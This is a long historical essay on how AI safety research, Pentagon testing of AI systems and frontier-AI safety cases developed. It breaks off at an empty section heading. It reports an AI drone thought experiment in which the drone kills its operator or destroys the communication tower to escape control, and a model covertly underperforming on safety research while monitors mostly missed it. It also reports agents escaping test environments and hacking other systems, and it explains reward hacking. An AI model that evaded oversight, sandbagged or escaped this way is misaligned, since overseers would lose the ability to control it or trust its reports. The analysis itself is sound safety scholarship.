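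Open Philanthropy provided $55 million to start CSET, more than eight times the total of the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015, which it had also helped fund. It later helped fund Scharre's 2021 article. Within a few years, people who worried about advanced AI had therefore become important funders of research on AI and national security.

The connections also included critics of military AI. Toner and Eckersley had both contributed to a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. But shared funding and acquaintances show only that ideas could have spread this way. The commission's emphasis on testing, for example, could equally well have come from the Pentagon's long experience of buying weapons that did not work.

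### Why a military might skip the tests

Scharre argued in 2016 that accidents with autonomous weapons were unavoidable. In 2021 he was more concerned with the pressure to field weapons early. He denied there was an AI arms race in the usual sense, since the Pentagon was spending about $5 billion a year on AI research, or 0.7% of its budget. But he thought talk of a race could lead countries to cut corners on testing.

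Scharre cited *Concrete Problems* once, together with a list of failure modes from Microsoft, to support the claim that AI systems can be brittle, unreliable and insecure. He used the paper much more loosely than Eckersley did. His argument did not depend on any of its five problems, and most of his evidence came from ordinary military aircraft.

One was the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. A helicopter that descends too fast can sink into the air its own rotors have pushed down and lose lift, a condition called vortex ring state. Engineers had planned 103 tests of how the V-22 behaved in this condition, but under schedule pressure the program ran 33. In April 2000 a V-22 crashed because of vortex ring state, killing 19 service members. Slow procurement does not prevent such haste. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first concept to deployment, yet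 it went into production before its first test flight.

A simple game shows how competition can produce the same result. Suppose two countries are developing the same weapon and each can either test it fully or cut the tests short. Cutting them gets the weapon into service sooner. A country that fields it first gains 3 points and its rival loses 3. A country that cuts its tests also loses 2 points, on average, through accidents. The first number in each cell is country A's result and the second is B's:

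| | B tests fully | B cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| **A cuts tests** | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each country does better by cutting its tests, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up at −2, although both would have done better if both had tested fully. If countries lose 4 points from accidents instead of 2, each does better by testing fully. A then gets 0 when B tests fully and −3 when B doesn't, compared with −1 and −4 if A cuts its tests. In this game, countries test fully when they expect to lose more from accidents than they would gain from the lead.

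Eckersley believed that every side would gain from talks on accidental escalation, whatever the others did. That may be true of talks, but whether governments fully test their systems depends on what they believe about accidents, so the United States has a reason to publicize the dangers. The commission recommended that it do so, and that it warn in particular that unsafe systems could accidentally escalate a conflict.

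Scharre pointed out that nobody knows the accident rate of a new technology in advance, and that organizations under pressure may persuade themselves it is low, as NASA did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He added that militaries are used to accidents, which caused nearly a third of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020. He recommended that governments invest visibly in testing and safety research, since rivals are more likely to believe a commitment that costs money.

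### An unfinished merger

The draft that Wang and Englander wrote for the Johns Hopkins institute was the fullest attempt to combine safety engineering with AI safety research. They took their definition of assurance from the University of York and their account of alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) from AI researchers. They cited *Concrete Problems* both as a survey of technical work and for its example of a robot that knocks things over as it crosses a room.

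Wang and Englander started from the usual engineering procedure. Designers work with experts to list everything that could go wrong, then design against it and test the result. If a problem remains, they restrict the conditions in which people may use the system. Wang and Englander thought this worked well for an autopilot in open air but not for a car in a busy city, where nobody can list all the dangers. Machine learning makes the list even longer, because a powerful program searches a vast range of solutions and may find one its designers never considered. The problem gets harder if the system keeps learning in use or interacts with other AI systems.

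In a section on specification, Englander concluded that testing and monitoring were inadequate for many modern systems. He described research in which the program learns its objective from people instead of being given a written one. In imitation learning, the program copies what people do, so it generally cannot outperform them. In reward learning, it observes people's choices and infers what they were trying to achieve. In an assistance game, a person helps the program with the task while it is still learning what the person wants. These methods might teach a cleaning robot that its owner wants a clean floor and not a covered camera. But they typically assume that people know what they want and act accordingly, which Englander doubted.

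One of his examples shows how the communities could see different problems in the same failure. The White House had used the photo program that labeled dark-skinned people as gorillas to illustrate inadequate testing. Lewis would have put it under bias. Englander described it as partly a fault in the objective. The designers had trained the program to maximize its average accuracy, so mistaking a person for an animal counted no more than confusing two breeds of dog. More tests might have found the fault before release, and giving some errors more weight in training might have prevented it.

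Three of the documents differ widely in how they treat the problems from 2016:

| Problem | Eckersley, 2018 | Lewis, 2019 | Wang and Englander, about 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Only as unintended consequences in general | Harm to civilians and escalation, but not as a fault in the objective | Explained, with proposed penalties |
| Reward hacking | Explained with two games | Missing | The main topic of the section on specification |
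| Scalable oversight | Missing | Supervision of weapons in use only | Brief mention of ways to supervise very advanced systems |
| Safe exploration | Missing | Missing | A heading without text |
| Distributional shift | Explained as a danger in unfamiliar conditions | Brittleness only | Explained in the overview |

Wang and Englander completed only the overview and the section on specification. Their planned chapters on run-time monitoring, certification, and AI systems and safety engineering exist only as headings. As a result, the draft explains to engineers why they need AI research to supplement their methods, but not how to combine the two in a real project. For example, it doesn't explain what evidence a hazard analyst could use to show that a robot had learned the right objective.

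### Does better assurance speed up deployment?

Englander also questioned his own field in *Potential Risks From Advanced AI*, his slides for a talk from about the same period. He asked whether work on the safety of current systems might make people complacent, or might greatly increase the commercial and strategic value of AI and so intensify the race to build more powerful systems.

The reasoning behind this objection is that AI's unreliability keeps it out of many uses that governments and companies would pay for. JASON had called that unreliability a potential roadblock for the Pentagon, and Wang and Englander wrote that such problems had held back valuable applications. Research that makes AI more reliable also makes it more useful and attracts more investment, so powerful systems will arrive sooner. That is a problem if they are dangerous for reasons that nobody yet knows how to fix.

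Even ordinary accidents could become more common if safer systems are used more often. Suppose a new method of assurance cuts the accident rate of an autonomous aircraft from one in 1,000 missions to one in 10,000. If the military flew 1,000 missions a year before and now flies 20,000, the expected number of accidents rises from one a year to two. That may still be an improvement if the extra missions replace more dangerous ones by human crews, but may not be if nobody would otherwise have flown them.

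Lewis described how special operations forces in Afghanistan reviewed the way they chose targets because they were causing too many civilian casualties. The changes reduced the rate of civilian casualties and made their missions more successful. Lewis took this as proof that safety need not weaken a military. Someone who opposes the military's use of AI could conclude from the same example that safety research can also be weapons research.

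The Google employees who objected to Project Maven faced a practical version of this dispute. Engineers who refuse military work avoid helping to build weapons, but if Lewis was right that most of the expertise was in private companies, they also withhold knowledge of how the systems fail. Eckersley tried to separate the two kinds of help. He wanted militaries to fund research on making AI predictable and robust, and to prioritize it over direct military applications of machine learning.

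The best answer to the objection is that unreliability may not do much to stop militaries from deploying AI. The V-22 program went ahead with a third of its planned tests, and Toner and Arnold expected competition to push organizations into using AI before they understood the risks. If militaries will deploy AI anyway, withholding better assurance methods only makes the deployed systems worse. Some of those methods may also work on more advanced systems, although Englander noted that experts disagree about this. Even if they don't, developing them trains people and builds institutions that could respond to later problems.

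This answer is weaker if a country keeps its safety methods secret. Its rivals still see its new weapons and feel pressure to match them, but must do so without those methods. Eckersley expected militaries to be tempted to classify such research and urged them to publish it. He argued that in peacetime the United States has nothing to gain from Russian autonomous weapons that react unexpectedly to situations missing from their training data.

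The objection also applies more strongly to some kinds of research than to others. A monitor that keeps an autonomous weapon within set limits makes the weapon easier to approve. A better test may instead find a fault that stops the program, depending on whether anyone who sees the result has the authority to delay the weapon.

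## How military test and evaluation changed for AI, 2015 to 2026

By about 2015, Pentagon testers were asking how to assure a commander that 40 autonomous ships sent to hunt submarines for 90 days would not damage their own fleet. By the 3/n rule, even a full rehearsal without an incident would show, at 95% confidence, only that such deployments would average no more than about three incidents each.

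The military tests a new system in two phases. In developmental testing, engineers find out what the system can do and help its designers fix it. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions, and independent evaluators judge whether it would work in combat. Both phases suited a finished design whose behavior would stay the same. In the decade after 2015, the Pentagon rewrote much of its testing guidance to cover systems that learn from data and change with each update. It then began buying large language models faster than it developed ways to test them.

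### Why testers needed to see inside

Sparrow and colleagues saw no new difficulty in testing an anti-lock braking system, which compares a simple sensor reading with a threshold. A system that combines many sensors, keeps a model of its surroundings and works out its own options is much harder to test. If 20 conditions affect its behavior, such as rain, glare and the position of other vehicles, and each has five levels, there are 5^20 combinations, or about 95 trillion. Testing them all at one per second would take about three million years.

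Testers needed to know why a system had behaved as it did because they could try so few situations. Sparrow and colleagues divided a system's decisions into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action, and argued that external tests could not show which of these had gone wrong. One example was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, which was still under investigation when they wrote.

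The National Transportation Safety Board's findings, published the next year, supported the argument. The car's sensors had detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it lost the history of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. A test that recorded only whether the car stopped would not have revealed this fault, and better cameras alone might not have fixed it.

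Haugh and colleagues used the term "cognitive instrumentation" for measuring the internal states of such software, much as engineers measure temperature and pressure inside an engine. The measurements can help testers diagnose faults, predict behavior, set limits on use and give operators a sound basis for trust. But they are not an explanation on their own. A full record of a neural network's numbers is too complicated for anyone to understand, and a small sample may leave out the cause.

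Haugh and colleagues also set out ten recurring challenges from training materials the Pentagon was preparing in 2018. Several of these challenges changed the order of work. Designers had usually built a machine first and left tactics and training until later, but if a machine shares decisions with its crew, they have to settle early who decides what. Testers also had to check the training data and predict how a system that keeps learning would behave months after the test.

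Another challenge was safety on the test range. Testers had long relied on the training and common sense of human operators to prevent accidents. In an autonomous vehicle, unfinished software replaces the operator, and it probably still contains serious bugs. Haugh and colleagues added that AI's greatest successes had come in uses where mistakes do little harm, which is seldom true of weapons.

### From a single event to continuous testing

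In October 2020 the former senior national security officials Michèle Flournoy and Avril Haines, with Gabrielle Chefitz, argued in *Building Trust through Testing* that the Pentagon had to reform its test system to handle machine learning. The existing system suited hardware, which moves in order from development through testing to production. Developers repeat these stages for a learned model because they retrain it as they get new data.

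The Air Force had reorganized its testing for a new technology before. It established its test center in 1951 because new types of aircraft were arriving quickly and too many were crashing, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the Air Force. But a new aircraft took years to develop, while developers can retrain an AI model in days.

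The Pentagon's AI office, which had absorbed the Joint AI Center, published frameworks in April 2024 for testing how AI works with other equipment, with its operators and in realistic missions. That November, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive that sets requirements for military AI throughout its life. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, slides prepared for the Pentagon's developmental test office, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) likewise urged testers to stop thinking of their work as a single event.

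In February 2025, the Department of Defense published the fullest advice, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The guidebook cites the 2018 study on decision-making, and much of its reasoning about diagnosis resembles the study's. David Sparrow, the study's lead author, helped introduce the guidebook to users that June in a webinar, *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025).

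### Why a good average is not enough

Testers usually measure a weapon at a limited number of well-chosen points and estimate its performance between them. If a gun misses by two meters at ten kilometers and by four meters at twenty, they expect it to miss by about three at fifteen. Performance sometimes changes abruptly, but engineers generally know where. The Department of Defense gave the examples of an aircraft's behavior near the speed of sound and voice links whose delay approaches 200 milliseconds.

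No comparable theory predicts where a neural network will fail. Its failures may be scattered through ordinary conditions as well as extreme ones, so estimating its performance between test points makes it look more predictable than it is. When there are too many combinations to try, software testers often choose a set of tests that includes every possible pair of settings, which would take only a few dozen runs in the example with 20 conditions. This method works well if a fault depends on one or two settings, but it can miss a network's failure between the tested values.

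The Department of Defense therefore advised testers to measure typical and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, testers can use a program that searches for failures, using each result to choose the next test. If a network fails in one out of every 100,000 conditions, a thousand random tests have only about a 1% chance of finding a failure. A search can do much better if the results show whether it is getting closer, for example because the network's confidence falls near the fault. Without such a sign, it does little better than random testing. The search also needs a simulator that the testers have good reason to trust.

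The guidebook also gives advice on the developers' aims. Suppose a contract rewards the maker of a chemical weapons detector only for the share of attacks detected. Training will then favor a detector that sounds the alarm too readily. At one air sample a minute, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of clean samples will sound about 14 times a day, and the troops will soon ignore it. One that catches 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.01% of clean samples will sound about once a week. The second detector would probably protect the troops better, but its maker would earn less.

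*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes this same wrong-objective problem, but with a robot rather than a contractor. The Department of Defense also adopted the term "reward hacking" and called detecting it a key function of developmental testing for systems that learn by trial and error. It compared the behavior to office workers filling in forms carelessly because they are rewarded for the number they process.

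Larry Lewis's 2019 plan for the Navy left out reward hacking, so its inclusion in general Pentagon guidance is a change. The inclusion is weaker evidence that *Concrete Problems* influenced the Pentagon. The guidebook's references include York's AMLAS guidance but not *Concrete Problems*. By 2025 "reward hacking" was a common term in machine learning, and the Pentagon could have picked it up from many sources.

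The guidebook also gave testers more to do when a system has run-time assurance. Suppose a network errs on 1% of inputs. A monitor catches 90% of those errors but also rejects 5% of the correct answers, so a simpler backup handles about 5.9% of all inputs. If the backup errs 2% of the time, the error rate of the whole system falls to about 0.22%, and the backup causes more than half of the remaining errors. Testers therefore have to examine the backup, the monitor and the switch between them as well as the network.

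### The test sequence, step by step

The Pentagon set formal rules for operational tests of AI in December 2024. That month the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation signed a new test policy with five accompanying manuals, according to the director's office, DOT&E. The manual for AI is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). If the Army were buying a drone whose network looks for tanks, the main steps would be:

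1. The program's staff collect images and record where they came from. Developers train the network on one set and tune it on another. They share a third with the testers so that both sides measure the finished network in the same way.
2. The testers keep a fourth set secret. None of its images may appear in the other three. It includes conditions missing from the training images, and may include faulty inputs.
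3. The testers examine the network by itself, including its performance under attack. Training involves chance, so they allow for the possibility that the same images will produce a different network next time.
4. Engineers install the network on the drone, sometimes in compressed form. The testers check it again with the cameras, the other software and the crew, and study what happens when it makes a mistake.
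5. Soldiers fly the drone in realistic missions. Evaluators check whether the soldiers can predict its actions, notice when it behaves oddly and intervene in time. Simulations cover events that are too rare or dangerous to stage.
6. Other testers try to corrupt its data, deceive it or extract information from it.
7. After delivery, monitors look for changes in the data and in performance. The unit can disengage the network or return to an earlier version, and the program manager decides in advance what will trigger new tests.

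The manual requires several measures of performance because any one of them can mislead. Suppose the testers use 1,000 images, 50 of which show tanks. A network that never reports a tank is right about 95% of the images (its accuracy). Another network reports tanks in 60 images, and 45 of those images do show tanks. Its accuracy is only slightly higher, at 98%, but it finds 90% of the tanks (its recall), and 75% of its reports are correct (its precision). A commander would look mainly at recall if the main worry was missing an attack, and mainly at precision if it was hitting a school bus.

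AMLAS also calls for hiding test images from the developers, but this protection weakens as testers report what they find. If they report that the drone misses tanks in snow, the developers will add snowy images and the next version will do better. That is the purpose of testing, but the old test set is then less useful for finding the remaining faults. The manual therefore calls for adding new images to the hidden set over time.

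Monitoring in the field is harder to interpret than a test, because nobody knows the right answers. Suppose a network reported tanks in 6% of test images but reports them in 12% of the next 1,000 images from the field. Chance alone would almost never produce such a large change. The network may have started mistaking trucks for tanks, or the enemy may have sent more tanks. Monitoring can't distinguish between these causes, so someone has to investigate.

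### Fitting AI into the weapon-safety rules

A system can perform well in such tests and still contain a hazard they never triggered. The Pentagon therefore also requires a system safety analysis, usually under MIL-STD-882E, which was written for software with explicit requirements. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a Naval Postgraduate School report for naval aviation, examines how AI complicates that analysis.

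Analysts have no detailed specification to check a trained network against. One solution is to set limits on what the program can do and show that any behavior within them is safe. Kroll and Berzins thought this could help but warned that such arguments depend on assumptions that are hard to validate and may stop being true.

Data can also become misleading because people follow the system's advice. Suppose a program learns from maintenance records in which mechanics replaced an engine filter every 100 hours. It recommends the same interval, the mechanics follow it, and the new records appear to confirm the advice. Nobody learns whether 200 hours would be as safe. Kroll and Berzins warned that the gap between a system's model of the world and reality can grow unnoticed in this way and then close suddenly, as in a stock market crash.

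They also advised analysts to ask whether a system will encounter things outside its categories. A scanner at a gate may need to recognize only the people on a staff list, but a weapon's camera will see all kinds of objects. If its network can choose only among ten types of vehicle, it will misclassify any vehicle of an eleventh type. Designers can add a "none of the above" category, but it is hard to establish how reliably the network will use it.

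Kroll and Berzins's most important warning for weapon safety was that people supervising automated systems often fail to detect faults and intervene. Under MIL-STD-882E, software needs less analysis if someone has time to do so. The extensive research they cited showed that supervisors get tired of alarms, lose skills they seldom use, or misunderstand what the machine is doing. People in the studies they cited also rated advice from machines lower than advice from humans, regardless of its quality, but followed the machines' advice more often.

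Experience and training do not remove the problem. Kroll and Berzins pointed to the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 and a 2017 collision involving the destroyer USS John S. McCain, in which trained crews misread signals from their own equipment. An analyst should therefore ask for evidence that operators can notice a fault, understand it and override the system in the time available. Without that evidence, it is safer to grade the software as though no one were supervising it.

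Kroll and Berzins considered a system assured when a skeptical expert who has seen as much of it as necessary believes it will have a stated property under stated conditions. They found that assurance arguments for military AI were still ad hoc and incomplete, both for systems that learn from data and for those based on experts' rules.

Three years later, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) brought more of the safety engineers' methods into testing. It observed that when no human is in control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. It recommended methods including assurance cases, run-time assurance and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

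Nancy Leveson, who had helped show in the 1980s that separately written programs share errors, developed STPA to find accidents in which no part breaks. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive reports. For each command, the analyst asks how harm could result if the controller gives it wrongly, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or ends it too soon. For example, an order to cease fire may reach a drone just after it launches a missile. The radio, software and missile have all worked as designed, but the engagement is unintended.

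### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London that an AI-controlled drone had attacked its own operator in a simulation. According to Hamilton, the drone earned points for destroying enemy air defenses, and when the operator stopped it from attacking some of them, it killed the operator. He said that after the drone was told not to do that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) describes Hamilton's story and how it was later discredited.

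The *Guardian* reported the story on June 1, and news outlets around the world repeated it. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton said he had been describing a thought experiment. "We've never run that experiment," he said, but he maintained that the outcome was plausible.

A simple calculation shows why he thought so. Suppose there are 20 targets worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on half of them. A drone that obeys gets 100 points, while one that kills the operator can get 200. If the designers deduct 150 points for killing the operator, that choice earns only 50. But destroying the tower also stops the operator's orders, and it still earns 200. The designers have penalized one way of escaping control without removing the reward for escaping it. The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems* covers its camera for the same reason.

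Critics of autonomous weapons said the case still showed an urgent need for international law to ensure human control. Wood, a philosopher at Ghent University, replied that the imaginary drone had been under human control, since the operator could forbid an attack. He thought the story should have reassured people in one respect, because militaries test weapons precisely to find such behavior, and a drone that attacked its operator in a test would fail the Pentagon's review.

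Wood also argued that a public outcry over every failed test would encourage developers to hide their failures. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters lost their navigation and fuel systems and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line. They got home safely, and engineers soon corrected the software. Wood suggested that if the manufacturer had known about the fault and feared cancellation, it might have kept the aircraft away from the date line and said nothing.

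His argument is sound but incomplete, because a test can reveal only behavior that the testers have made possible. The drone would pass in a simulator that did not let it destroy the operator or the tower. Like a weak cleaning robot, it might also pass because it had not yet learned enough to discover the trick. To find this behavior, testers need a simulator that allows it and a system capable enough to discover it.

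The episode is not evidence that any military drone has behaved this way. The evidence for reward hacking comes from real experiments without weapons, such as the one in which a speedboat program circled for bonus points. The Pentagon named reward hacking as a problem for testers 21 months after Hamilton's talk, but its guidebook does not connect the two.

### Foundation models arrive before the tests

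A network that detects tanks has one task, and people can check whether each answer is right. A foundation model, such as a large language model, can summarize a report, write software or suggest a plan of attack. The Department of Defense noted that ChatGPT's ability to write programs had surprised its developers. Testers may therefore have to find out which tasks a model can do reliably, as well as how well it does the intended one. The guidebook described generative AI testing as "still in its infancy."

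The manual for operational tests excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning until suitable procedures matured. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was preparing to use generative AI. It set up Task Force Lima to study the technology in August 2023, and its AI office issued guidelines and a toolkit for using it responsibly in December 2024. The Pentagon then awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI in June 2025 and to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July.

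The normal test sequence is difficult to apply to these models, starting with the first step. Under the manual, program managers should give testers access to training data and technical details, but AI companies usually keep these secret. Testers also need questions that were not in the model's training data. Anything published on the internet might have been, so they have to write new questions or use classified material. They also cannot test every possible prompt, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, a prompt of only 100 fragments has about 10^470 possible forms.

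In March 2025 CNAS's *Safe and Effective* argued that rigorous testing had become more critical than ever, citing reports of AI-guided drones in Ukraine and AI targeting in Gaza. Two months later Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the operational test office from 94 people to no more than 46. The office had issued the new AI manual less than six months earlier. Hegseth said the cuts would remove duplication and save more than $300 million a year.

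The military services' own agencies run most operational tests, so testing continued after the cuts. The office approves test plans for major programs and reports the results independently to the secretary and Congress. With half the staff, it is less able to notice when a service has made a test too easy or left part of it out, as the V-22 program did. The loss is greater for AI because evaluators need specialist knowledge to tell whether a test of a neural network is adequate.

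Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 put even more emphasis on speed. It called for the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment." Pentagon policy thus included a term from AI safety research, but treated alignment as something that might have to wait. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute had already warned that the rush to adopt AI was weakening established safety thresholds.

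Faster testing is reasonable because a newer model may be more reliable than the one it replaces, and a six-month test may produce results for a model that nobody uses anymore. Thirty days may be enough to test a program that drafts routine letters, but a model that helps choose targets would need the full sequence of hidden data, trials with troops and deliberate attacks, which takes much longer. The time for testing should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, as it does in MIL-STD-882E and DO-178C.

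In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress directed the Pentagon to create a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. It also ordered a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. Nine years earlier, JASON had advised the Pentagon to keep its investment in general AI modest because it saw no sign of a revolution.

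### The school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026 brought AI targeting into large-scale use. Newsweek (November 2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that the Maven targeting system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir, a data-analysis company, now supplies Maven, which grew out of the program that Google abandoned in 2018. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

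Press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the first author of *Concrete Problems*. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that he had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

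These accounts do not necessarily conflict. If an old record listed the school as a military building, the software could have processed the record correctly and still put the school on a list of targets. A test of how well the software recognizes buildings would not expose that problem. Testers would have to include out-of-date records on purpose and check whether the software flagged them or the people using it noticed them.

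Human involvement does not show that the review was careful. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a single team had approved them all, it would have had little more time for each than the Patriot crew had before it shot down the Tornado. With 20 teams working around the clock, each target could have had nearly half an hour. No public account states how many reviewers there were or how long they spent on the school.

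Software that only recommends targets also falls outside some of the Pentagon's strictest guidance. Directive 3000.09 governs weapon systems, and the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". More general AI guidance can still apply to these aids. But if people follow a machine's advice as readily as Kroll and Berzins reported, such software may need testing as demanding as that for software that fires weapons.

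The public evidence does not show whether AI caused the error, what tests Maven had passed, or whether better tests would have saved the children. Investigators would need to know how old the school's record was, what the software displayed, what warnings people had received and how long the reviewer had to decide. Internal logs, which Sparrow and colleagues recommended in 2018, could help answer these questions if the system kept them and the Pentagon releases their contents.

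## Safety cases in AI laboratories and the objections of safety engineers, 2020 to 2026

While military testers were adding reward hacking to their guidebooks, AI researchers were borrowing from safety engineers, first the vocabulary of hazards and a few years later the safety case. Several safety engineers objected that the researchers had adopted the terms without the accompanying practices.

### A list of problems sorted by hazard

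John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and, five years later, its successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, with Hendrycks and Carlini (2021). *Unsolved Problems* describes hazards as factors that could cause harm, and sorts research by how it addresses them. Robustness makes a system less vulnerable to hazards, monitoring reduces exposure to them, and alignment keeps the system from creating them. "External safety" deals with hazards around the system, such as insecure computers.

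They defined risk as the prevalence of a hazard multiplied by people's exposure to it and by the harm it does. Their example was a wet floor. If the floor is wet one day in ten, visitors ignore the warning sign one time in five, and one in 100 of those who walk on the wet floor falls, the risk is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01, or one fall in 5,000 visits. A fan that halves the time the floor stays wet halves the risk. Unlike the Pentagon's risk matrix, their definition splits the probability into parts that designers can reduce separately.

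Some of the borrowing came directly from the military. Hendrycks and colleagues cited a 1984 aircraft safety report, written for the Department of Defense, that found about 75% of the most critical safety decisions are made early in development. They also adapted four categories of risk from the Pentagon's 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review, a strategy document rather than a safety standard. They did not adopt safety engineers' procedures, such as severity grades or a rule about who may accept a remaining risk.

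They stopped there because methods for electromechanical hardware had not carried over well to software, and they expected software methods not to carry over to machine learning. Nobody can divide a neural network into separate modules and check each one, or correct it with a short patch. Large models also acquire abilities their developers did not plan. The language model GPT-3, for example, learned some arithmetic although nobody had specifically trained it to. This is a serious problem for hazard analysts, who normally start from a list of what the system does.

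### From a company policy to an argument about one model

Safety cases reached the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, in 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed that developers use them to justify the claim that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They described four kinds of argument:

- **Inability:** the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
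- **Control:** it might be capable, but safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause a catastrophe but reliably won't.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge it safe. This is meant for much more powerful systems.

That October, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI explained in *Safety cases for frontier AI* how a company might use such a document. They started from the safety frameworks that 16 companies had promised to publish and four already had. These company-wide policies typically name the dangerous abilities that would require extra safeguards. A safety case would have to explain why a particular model that falls short of those abilities is safe enough to release. One team would write it, another would review it, and senior managers would decide, treating the model as unsafe until the argument convinced them otherwise.

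The idea of using safety cases for AI spread quickly. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) made them a research program in 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both included them in their safety frameworks.

Buhl and colleagues gave a sample target of keeping the chance that a model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. By the 3/n rule, an operating record would have to cover 30 million years to support that number. They expected early safety cases to use broader aims, such as "no unacceptable risk," and to measure models' abilities instead of risk. They also conceded there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, although most practitioners think they do.

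### An argument that a model cannot help a hacker

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, several of whom worked at the UK institute, wrote out an inability argument for cyberattacks. They used Claims Arguments Evidence, a notation from safety engineering, and listed "defeaters," or ways a claim could turn out to be false. They credited templates for autonomous vehicles that Heidy Khlaaf, later a leading critic of the AI companies, had co-written in 2021.

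Their central claim was that the model could not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. The tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a hacker has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. In simplified form, the argument runs as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
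|---|---|---|
| The developer has chosen the right attacks to consider | Expert analysis, checked by outsiders | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| The exercises resemble real attacks, and the pass mark is right | Experiments with people of different skill levels, expert opinion | The developer may choose exercises the model is bad at |
| The model scores below an apprentice | Test results, independent review | Mistakes in running or reading the tests |
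| The testers got the model's best performance | Extra training, added tools, records of the test runs | Attackers may have better methods or data, or the model may hold back |
| The developer can handle new kinds of attack | Monitoring, a plan for revising the case, a shutdown procedure | Harm may come too fast, or the developer may be reluctant to shut down a product |

The developer starts with the easiest attacks, assuming that a model that can't help with those won't help with harder ones. That assumption is plausible for people, who usually learn easy skills first, but AI systems are often good at something difficult and bad at something simple.

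The weakest part of the argument is the claim that testers saw the model's best performance, because they may have missed an ability the model has. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of the exercises and the model solves 18%. If someone later writes a better program for running the model as an agent, and its score rises to 45%, the central claim is false even though the model hasn't changed. Goemans and colleagues therefore wanted testers to keep improving the prompts and tools until further effort brought little gain, and to set the limit well below the dangerous level.

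They also considered sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In 2024 they thought that current models were very unlikely to be capable of it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and 16% when it was framed as capabilities research, so the first figure alone would have understated its ability by more than a third. OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed the behavior. A safety case can therefore no longer treat covert underperformance as hypothetical. However, OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts, so the result is not evidence that models fake cybersecurity tests.

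The last row of the table has a different weakness. Good monitoring and a shutdown procedure show that the developer would respond to a new kind of attack, but they don't show that the model won't enable one. Feakins and colleagues objected that the template connected this claim directly to its evidence, without the argument that should link them. A shutdown procedure is also of little use after a developer releases a model for anyone to download.

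The template treats each claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggested that later researchers attach probabilities. If the argument needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the claims are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. That might be good enough for deciding where to test next, but it leaves far more doubt than one in ten million.

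Buhl and colleagues predicted that inability arguments would stop working as models improved, and for cyberattacks they largely have. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The developer of a model that can do this has to argue instead that its safeguards hold. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

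### What the crash investigators blamed

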